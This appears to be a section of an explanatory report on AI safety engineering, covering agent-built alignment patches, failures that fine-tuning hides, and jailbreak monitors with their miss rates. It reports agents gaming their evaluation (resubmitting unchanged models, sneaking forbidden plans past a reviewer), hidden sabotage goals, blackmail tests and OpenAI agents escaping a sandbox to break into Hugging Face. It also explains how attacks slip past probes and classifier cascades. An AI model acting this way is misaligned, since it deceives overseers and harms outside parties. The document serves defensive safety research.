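Proposing a patch, training it and checking the result takes researchers a lot of time, so Anthropic has tried handing the work to AI agents. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a larger study with ten target failures:

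- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, meaning claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, in which the model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the results so far, wrote up a new method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods trained the target model on text it had generated.

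Chen and colleagues scored each patch by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% on a benchmark has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the closed fractions. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only one version of the failure. Chen and colleagues also rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following lay entirely below the original model's. A patch could therefore cause a small loss and still pass.

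To test the patches on unseen cases, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The patched models did better than the original for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is the more independent test, because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to audit. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents trained against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

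For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the researchers.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results, while the agents kept the best of about 150 scored attempts. The best of many noisy scores is also usually partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the ability check. This may be due as much to the format as to the researchers, who could have fixed a side effect had they seen it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either. They also gave some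 agents a human idea to start from, but this did not affect performance.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation.

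In an early trial on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 patched an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The patched model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

Anthropic's blog uses the study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title is more accurate. Agents need a benchmark to work against, so the method suits a flaw that developers already know how to measure. Benchmarks only approximate real use, and three ability tests could easily miss other damage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of research that looks compelling but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. Fixed benchmarks reduce that danger, but if a benchmark misrepresents the failure, the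 error carries over to every patch built on it.

### Whether the failure is gone or hidden

If the failure rate falls after a patch, the patch may have removed the cause, or the model may now fail only in conditions that nobody tested. OpenAI makes this point about scheming, but a failure can also become hidden without scheming.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced hidden failures with ordinary fine-tuning. They started with the known effect that a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then applied several remedies that other researchers had proposed.

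One remedy that closely resembles a patch is further training on good behavior. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when the instructions asked it to format its answer as Python code, as in the original training, the rate of harmful answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. The patch had helped a great deal, but ordinary tests would have missed most of the remaining problem.

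Mixing harmless conversations into the insecure code from the start made the effect much larger. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but it did so 25% of the time with the code format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was for fishing.

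Developers can look for a hidden failure by adding features of the data that taught the model the flaw to their test prompts, but only if they know or can guess which data that was. They can also use tests that look very different from the patch's training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitations of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training taught broader principles. Replaying real incidents can test conditions that a test designer would not think of.

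Deliberate attacks can show that a failure is still there. In the anti-scheming study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then applied the safety training. The Decoder reports that the sabotage was no longer visible after training but returned under adversarial prompts. If attackers find nothing, the evidence is weaker, and its value depends on how hard they tried. For scheming, developers should also compare cases the model recognises as tests with cases it takes to be real, because a patch that works equally well in both is more likely to work after release.

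An explanation of the cause that makes correct predictions is better still. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude blackmailed people because its safety training was almost all chat, with no examples of tool use. They added tool descriptions to the training environments without changing the users' requests, and the failure rate on the blackmail-style tests fell faster, even though the tools were not useful for those requests. This supports their explanation and gives some reason to expect improvement beyond the cases they tested. OpenAI hopes to get more direct evidence from methods that reveal a model's motives, but for now it relies on the model's written reasoning. It warns developers not to train that reasoning to look good, because doing so would make it useless as evidence.

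Even good evidence that a patch removed one failure is weak evidence about others. A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reported four more failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. A safety case that relies on a patch for blackmail should therefore claim only that the patch reduces blackmail.

### Losing a patch to later training

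A patch that works at release can lose its effect if someone fine-tunes the model later. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights and does not automatically preserve the patched behaviour. If the old behaviour scores better on the new task, training will push the model back towards it.

The Decoder reports that researchers in the anti-scheming study took a model that had received the safety training and trained it further for performance alone. Covert actions became more common again, and the model referred to the safety specification less often.

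Kutasov and colleagues had a better result when they trained small Claude models on documents about the constitution and then applied reinforcement learning. The improvement from the documents lasted and grew. But the reinforcement learning also aimed to make the model harmless, so it rewarded the same kind of behavior as the patch. The two results are consistent if a patch's survival depends on what the later training rewards. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their patches would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

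As a precaution, the original developer can keep some of the patch's examples in any later training, but an operator who fine-tunes the model on its own data may have neither the examples nor the tests. The safety case should therefore state whether its claims cover fine-tuned versions. An activation cap has a similar problem, because its axis and threshold come from measurements of the old weights and may not fit the new ones.

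Revalidating a model after an update includes repeating the patch's tests, but the update can make those tests less trustworthy. OpenAI found that ordinary training to improve a model's abilities also made it more aware of being tested. Such training could weaken a patch while making the model better at recognising the tests that should reveal that weakening.

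## Monitors that run beside the model

Unlike a patch, a monitor does not depend on the model's weights staying as they were trained, and a separate team can build, test and replace it without changing the model. However, the model still fails as often as before, so the safety case depends on the monitor catching each failure before it causes harm.

### What a monitor reads

Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors for perception systems by what they read. The simplest kind reads only the model's input, as SMIRK's ghost detector does. That is enough to detect fog or water on the lens, and this kind of monitor works well if the model rarely errs within clear operating conditions. But two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the model may still get an image wrong that the monitor classes as ordinary.

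A monitor can also read the model's internal activity, which reflects how that model processed the input. Engineers must decide which layers to use, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which work best. Other monitors check the output for probable errors, such as a pedestrian who keeps appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. A car can also compare the network's output with readings from a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner. Developers of chat assistants cannot make this comparison because no simple sensor measures whether an answer is dangerous.

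For a language model, an input classifier reads the prompt and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The conversation is needed to tell whether "Add the second ingredient slowly" comes from a recipe for a cake or a poison. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations.

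### What a monitor learns from

Ferreira and colleagues object to relying on out-of-distribution detectors, because a model can fail on familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones safely. They want engineers to judge a monitor by how well it catches the model's errors. When the flaw is known, developers can train the monitor on recorded failures and examples of harmless use.

The harmless examples used to train a monitor need as much care as the harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts supplied harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. Without such examples, a probe could do well in training by flagging everything about computer security, and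 would then block the people who defend computers.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor produces a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more failures but interrupts more harmless uses. The table shows this with invented numbers for a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges interrupted | Share of alarms that are genuine |
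| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 20,000 (2%) | 0.5% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 8% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 (0.01%) | 38% |

Even at the high threshold, most alarms are false, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. At the low threshold, a person checking every alarm would read about 200 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more harmful exchanges. To reduce both kinds of error, developers need a better monitor.

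Developers often start from the number of false alarms they can accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) mostly compared Anthropic's classifiers at thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They then counted the attacks that got through. Fixing the false alarm rate makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can catch more attacks by refusing more often.

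Kramár and colleagues instead gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error rate. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in these false alarms counted as much as a rise of one percentage point in missed attacks. False alarms on harmless security questions had a weight of only 2, because the team considered occasional ones acceptable. This weight affected only the final comparison of probes, because the data used to set thresholds contained no such questions.

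Both methods produce a workable product, but neither starts from how much harm is tolerable. A safety case still has to show that the monitor misses few enough attacks at the chosen threshold.

### What happens after an alarm

The right threshold also depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which depend on the fallback. Since handing control to the driver and braking hard can both be dangerous, Ferreira and colleagues would prefer a car to switch to a simpler controller that does not need the faulty component. But such controllers are hard to design when the car depends on learned vision to locate itself.

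When a monitor flags an exchange, a chat assistant can send it to a second, more accurate monitor. The user notices nothing unless the second monitor also flags it, so many more false alarms are acceptable from the first.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the monitoring system breaks down. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes OpenAI's Control Room, which can halt research jobs that use the company's models. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. If Control Room goes down, the software denies every request. This default is safe for research jobs because they can wait, but a car travelling at speed has no equally safe default.

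### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented monitors on a commercial language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which was meant to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many detailed and reliable answers, so a jailbreak that gets only one answer matters much less.

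The training data came from a list of rules that the team called a constitution, which is separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave. The rules list permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as obtaining controlled chemicals. A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each category. The team then varied them through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak styles, and mixed in a large pool of harmless text. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data.

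The system had an input classifier and an output classifier. At every token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could stop before the answer was finished.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An estimated 183 active participants attacked it for more than 3,000 hours, and none of their reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to succeed, but only because of a fault in the surrounding software, which could send users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, because the classifier had detected the harm.

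The team also used a sample of the red team's prompts to compare safeguards. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests gave harmful answers to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than the training did, but they came from the prototype, which had a very high refusal rate. The starting rate was low, probably because red teamers had softened many of the questions to get past the safeguards.

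A second version used a smaller model for the classifiers, more examples of harmless subjects and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%.

The two sets of results should not be combined, because a safety case that cited both the 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38% refusal figure would describe a system that nobody had tested. People spent those hours attacking the prototype, which refused too much to be useful. The version with few refusals had faced only automated attacks, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*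 reports that a bug bounty programme, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, turned up one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

### The January 2026 system

Further testing of the first generation revealed attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that read both together. It resisted attacks better but used about 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

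They reduced the compute needed for monitoring with a cascade, in which a lightweight monitor checks everything and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags. Both stages of their first cascade were separate language models, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. The first stage still used about 77% of the compute because it had to process all the traffic.

The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a probe as the first stage. As the model writes, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial. The system then combines the two scores:

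final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system refuses. If the classifier instead gives −3, indicating higher confidence that the exchange is harmless, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. A low enough classifier score can therefore outweigh the probe's score.

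### How the probe works

At each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the guarded model and multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training. It adds the results together with a constant, then converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights and b is the constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95%, and −3 becomes about 5%. The scores in the previous formula are these sums before σ is applied.

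Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's training penalty a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's score at that token. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of 3 and −1, the first would receive about 98% of the weight. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless, while training still heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

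They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so a single odd word does not trigger an alarm. In use, a running average that favours recent tokens has the same effect and needs less memory. Each technique reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. Anthropic had earlier found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The newer probe almost matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 in tests on about 7,000 red-team exchanges. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more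 often, which is a reason not to let its flags alone trigger refusals.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic paid red teamers to attack each system by finding one method that would get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

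| System | Compute, relative to the first generation | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per thousand red-team queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The saving in compute is large. The percentages compare the safeguards' compute use. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the model it guards.

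The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation system for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two systems before it.

The figures for serious weaknesses rest on very few events. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the first generation and one in 198,000 against the final system. If the final system were as weak as the first, they would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The difference is suggestive but weak evidence for a safety case. The calculation also treats the queries as independent, although red teamers build on what they have already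 tried. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the payments and replaced half the questions between the second and third tests.

A footnote in the paper gives a more serious caveat. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The table doesn't count these, so a low rate in a bounty programme does not show that a system will withstand the most capable attackers. The result that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system also comes from the bounty programme, in which participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours.

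### Why a probe and a classifier miss different attacks

Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss about 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. A safety case that multiplies the two miss rates therefore needs evidence that the monitors fail independently.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how different monitors ranked the same red-team exchanges by how suspicious they were. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

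A likely reason is that the separate classifiers both read the text from outside the model and learned from the same data, so the same wording may mislead both. The probe reads the guarded model's activations. An attacker can disguise a request to get past an outside classifier, but the guarded model still has to understand the request to give a useful answer, and that understanding may show in its activations. Anthropic similarly argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output.

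The probe is only partly independent of the classifiers. It learned from the same collection of exchanges, and another Constitutional Classifier supplied its labels, so any mistake in those labels could affect both stages. Cunningham and colleagues also measured the agreement using a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agreement across all exchanges is also an indirect measure, because a safety case depends on how often both monitors miss the same attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write software and others that check it, proposes measuring shared failures separately for each class of fault. A checker may fail independently of the writer on memory errors but make the same mistakes about access permissions. The same approach would suit monitors, with a separate figure for each type of jailbreak or language. *Decorrelation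 Is Not Complementarity* (2026) adds that competent monitors tend to make similar errors, so developers should measure the benefit of combining the specific monitors they deploy.

A cascade limits the benefit further, because the classifier receives only what the probe escalates and cannot catch an attack that the probe scores as harmless. If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the combined score catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93% of all attacks. Even a perfect classifier could not raise that above 98%. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

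They can also check what the first stage lets through. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity that its probes let through and sends it to the next stage for review. This would catch only about one in twenty of the probes' misses, but it lets the company estimate how many there are.

### Probes on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues' study of probes shows how much a monitor's performance can depend on the kind of input. The researchers compared different probe designs with each other and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

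| Test | Simple averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on very long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses on attacks that an AI model had rewritten | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

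The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. This works for short prompts, but the long ones ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short harmful request barely changed the average. The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It needed no long training examples, which would have made training 22 times as expensive.

Using the highest score can cause more false alarms on longer texts, because they offer more chances for one. One of the other designs flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, while the chosen probe flagged 1.2%, so the design details matter a great deal. A cascade helped here too. When the probe's least certain 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

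Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini. The chosen probe missed more than two-fifths of the rewritten attacks (last row of the table), which limits what a safety case could claim for the Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The 8.6% miss rate on short attacks would therefore be the wrong figure to use for people who keep rewording their requests.

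### Monitoring models that use tools

When a model can run code and use other software, a monitor has to follow what the model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the model on the work it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

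The overhead is much higher than the 1% for Anthropic's classifiers, partly because the system does more. Probes check every token, and later stages examine the model's reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit reports that some of the most sensitive work, including the training of OpenAI's leading models, skips the probes and goes straight to review by another AI model. Skipping the probes gives up most of the saving of a cascade.

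An alert after 30 minutes would be useless for a chat assistant, which can finish a harmful answer in seconds, but it may be early enough for an agent that needs hours to cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and OpenAI had already studied the incident when it built the improved monitors.

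A real escape in September is better evidence. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But during the July evaluations, OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for this kind of behaviour, so their accuracy made no difference. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

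## How to calculate the risk that remains

A safety case that relies on a monitor has to estimate how many failures will still get through. The simplest calculation combines the model's failure rate with the monitor's coverage:

residual failure rate = model failure rate × (1 − coverage)

If a model fails 1,000 times in a million cases and the monitor stops 91.1% of those failures, 89 remain. This calculation is correct as long as the 91.1% was measured on the same model in the same kind of use. It goes wrong when a developer measures the percentage once and treats it as a fixed property of the monitor.

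### Why coverage changes with the model

Most monitors catch some kinds of failure better than others. Suppose a monitor stops 99% of type A failures but only 20% of type B. The developer then retrains the model, which removes most of the type A failures and adds some type B failures. The table gives invented numbers for a million cases.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
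| Type A failures | 900 | 90 |
| Type B failures | 100 | 150 |
| All failures of the model | 1,000 | 240 |
| Type A failures that the monitor misses | 9 | 0.9 |
| Type B failures that the monitor misses | 80 | 120 |
| All failures that remain | 89 | about 121 |
| Coverage | 91.1% | 49.6% |

The model now fails 76% less often, but the monitor misses 36% more failures than before. The monitor still catches each type of failure at the same rate. Its overall coverage fell because most of the failures it catches easily no longer happen. A developer who reused the old coverage of 91.1% would predict about 21 missed failures, less than a fifth of the true number.

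Coverage can fall without making the system less safe. If type B failures had stayed at 100, coverage would have fallen to 57%, but the number of remaining failures would also have fallen, from 89 to 81. The system becomes less safe only if the failures that the monitor tends to miss become more common. In this example, it becomes less safe if there are more than 110 type B failures.

Calculating the remaining failures for each type separately and adding them up is safer. The sum stays valid after retraining if the monitor still catches each type as well as before, but the developer has to know the types. In the SMIRK braking system, most of the ghost detector's errors involved one type of pedestrian, the road worker, which a single figure for all pedestrians would have hidden.

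### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in simulated driving. They trained a neural network to drive a car and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. A separate monitor, the same for all five versions, used a laser scanner to track obstacles and braked when the car was about to hit something.

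Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each run without the monitor lasted until the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers then replayed the driver's recorded actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Braking earlier on a false alarm would have slowed the car, which might then never have met the hazard they wanted to study. Coverage here is the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented. Crash rates in the table are per kilometre.

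| Traffic | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightest | Crashes without monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| Double pedestrians | Crashes without monitor | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
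| | Crashes with monitor | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| Double vehicles | Crashes without monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| Double both | Crashes without monitor | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| | Crashes with monitor | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

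Version 5 drove best at every level of traffic, but the monitor's coverage was lowest with that version. With double the vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The same reversal appears at the other three levels, although in the lightest traffic the difference is only 4% and could come from rounding. With extra pedestrians, version 4 drove slightly better than version 3 on its own, but crashed about 7% more often with the monitor on.

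Averaged over the four levels, the car with the monitor crashed 0.154 times per kilometre under version 2 and 0.174 times under version 5. Someone who combined version 5's own crash rate with the coverage measured on version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the driver learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor had helped, and that the hazards it still created were harder. The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the driver, but this result was almost certain because its braking could prevent crashes, while braking for a false alarm could not cause them. The false alarm rate was between 0.4% and 1%, and the simulation ran at ten steps per second. If the rate is per step, as the set-up suggests, a rate of 0.8% would mean a false alarm every 12 or 13 seconds on average. No real car could brake that often, and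 a less sensitive monitor would probably have had lower coverage.

The simulated driver was also far worse than anything on the road. Without the monitor, even version 5 crashed every two to three and a half kilometres. The study covers a single course of training and gives no margins of error. Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers only as proof that the effect can happen, and say they do not know whether it is common. Even so, a safety case cannot simply assume that the effect is absent. They advise assessing the driver and monitor together whenever the driver changes.

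### From a laser rule to a learned monitor

The monitor in this study was hand-written software, but the explanation does not depend on that. A monitor's coverage will shift whenever it catches some kinds of failure better than others and training changes how often each kind occurs. Learned monitors also catch some kinds better than others. Google's Gemini probe, for example, performed differently on short attacks and rewritten ones.

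Retraining the model can also change the share of each type of failure that a probe catches, because the probe reads the model's activations and retraining changes them. The developer then cannot rely on the old figures even for a type-by-type calculation. However, developers can retrain a learned monitor on the new model's failures, which may be easier than writing new rules.

Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training the driver on the monitor's alerts would make the loss of coverage worse. It probably would, because training on failures that the monitor flags will mostly remove failures that it already catches.

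A safety case that relies on both a patch and a monitor can underestimate the remaining risk if it treats the two as independent. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the original model's failures, and a patch then removes 90% of the original failures. Multiplying the 10% that each misses gives an estimate that 1% of the original failures will get through. But if the patch removed exactly the failures that the monitor was already catching, 10% still get through, the same as with the monitor alone.

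Coverage can also rise from one version to the next. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studies AI agents that write programs so that a task can run without the agent. The programs include checks meant to call the agent back when something goes wrong. In one task, the programs added and removed capacity for a simulated online service. Over three generations, the share of failures the checks missed fell from 95% to 79% and then 64%. The checks were ordinary code. Each generation had its own checks, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of changing the program alone.

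Coverage also depends on who chooses the failures. Cao and colleagues altered the rules of the arcade game Seaquest so that programs would fail. The checks missed 39% of failures under the nine changes that the researchers wrote, and 59% under changes from isolated AI sessions that had not seen the programs. A developer who measured coverage only on the researchers' changes would have underestimated the miss rate under the AI sessions' changes by about a third.

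### When engineers can multiply two failure rates

Nuclear and aviation engineers have long faced a similar problem with pairs of safety systems, which they call channels. As with two monitors, multiplying the failure rates underestimates how often both channels fail together if some demands are hard for both. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times more often.

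Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the two channels' probabilities of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both. In the example, the product is 0.000001 and the covariance is 0.000099, so nearly all the risk comes from the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers typically don't know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

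They found a way to avoid it when one channel is very simple. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no design faults and so, random hardware faults aside, may never fail.

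Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that channel B is not perfect. Then:

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB

The system fails only if both channels fail, which is impossible if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, engineers assume the worst case, that B fails whenever A does. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so learning that it is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on a given demand. Engineers can therefore multiply the probability that A fails on a demand by the probability that B is imperfect, without knowing the covariance.

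In practice, both channels might share a fault, such as a misunderstanding of what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for this:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest that a well-designed system could support values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. The result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so improving either channel could at most halve the total. Their version for a monitored system has a similar term for anything the monitor shares with that system, such as a sensor. A probe shares a lot with the model it checks, because its only input is that model's activity.

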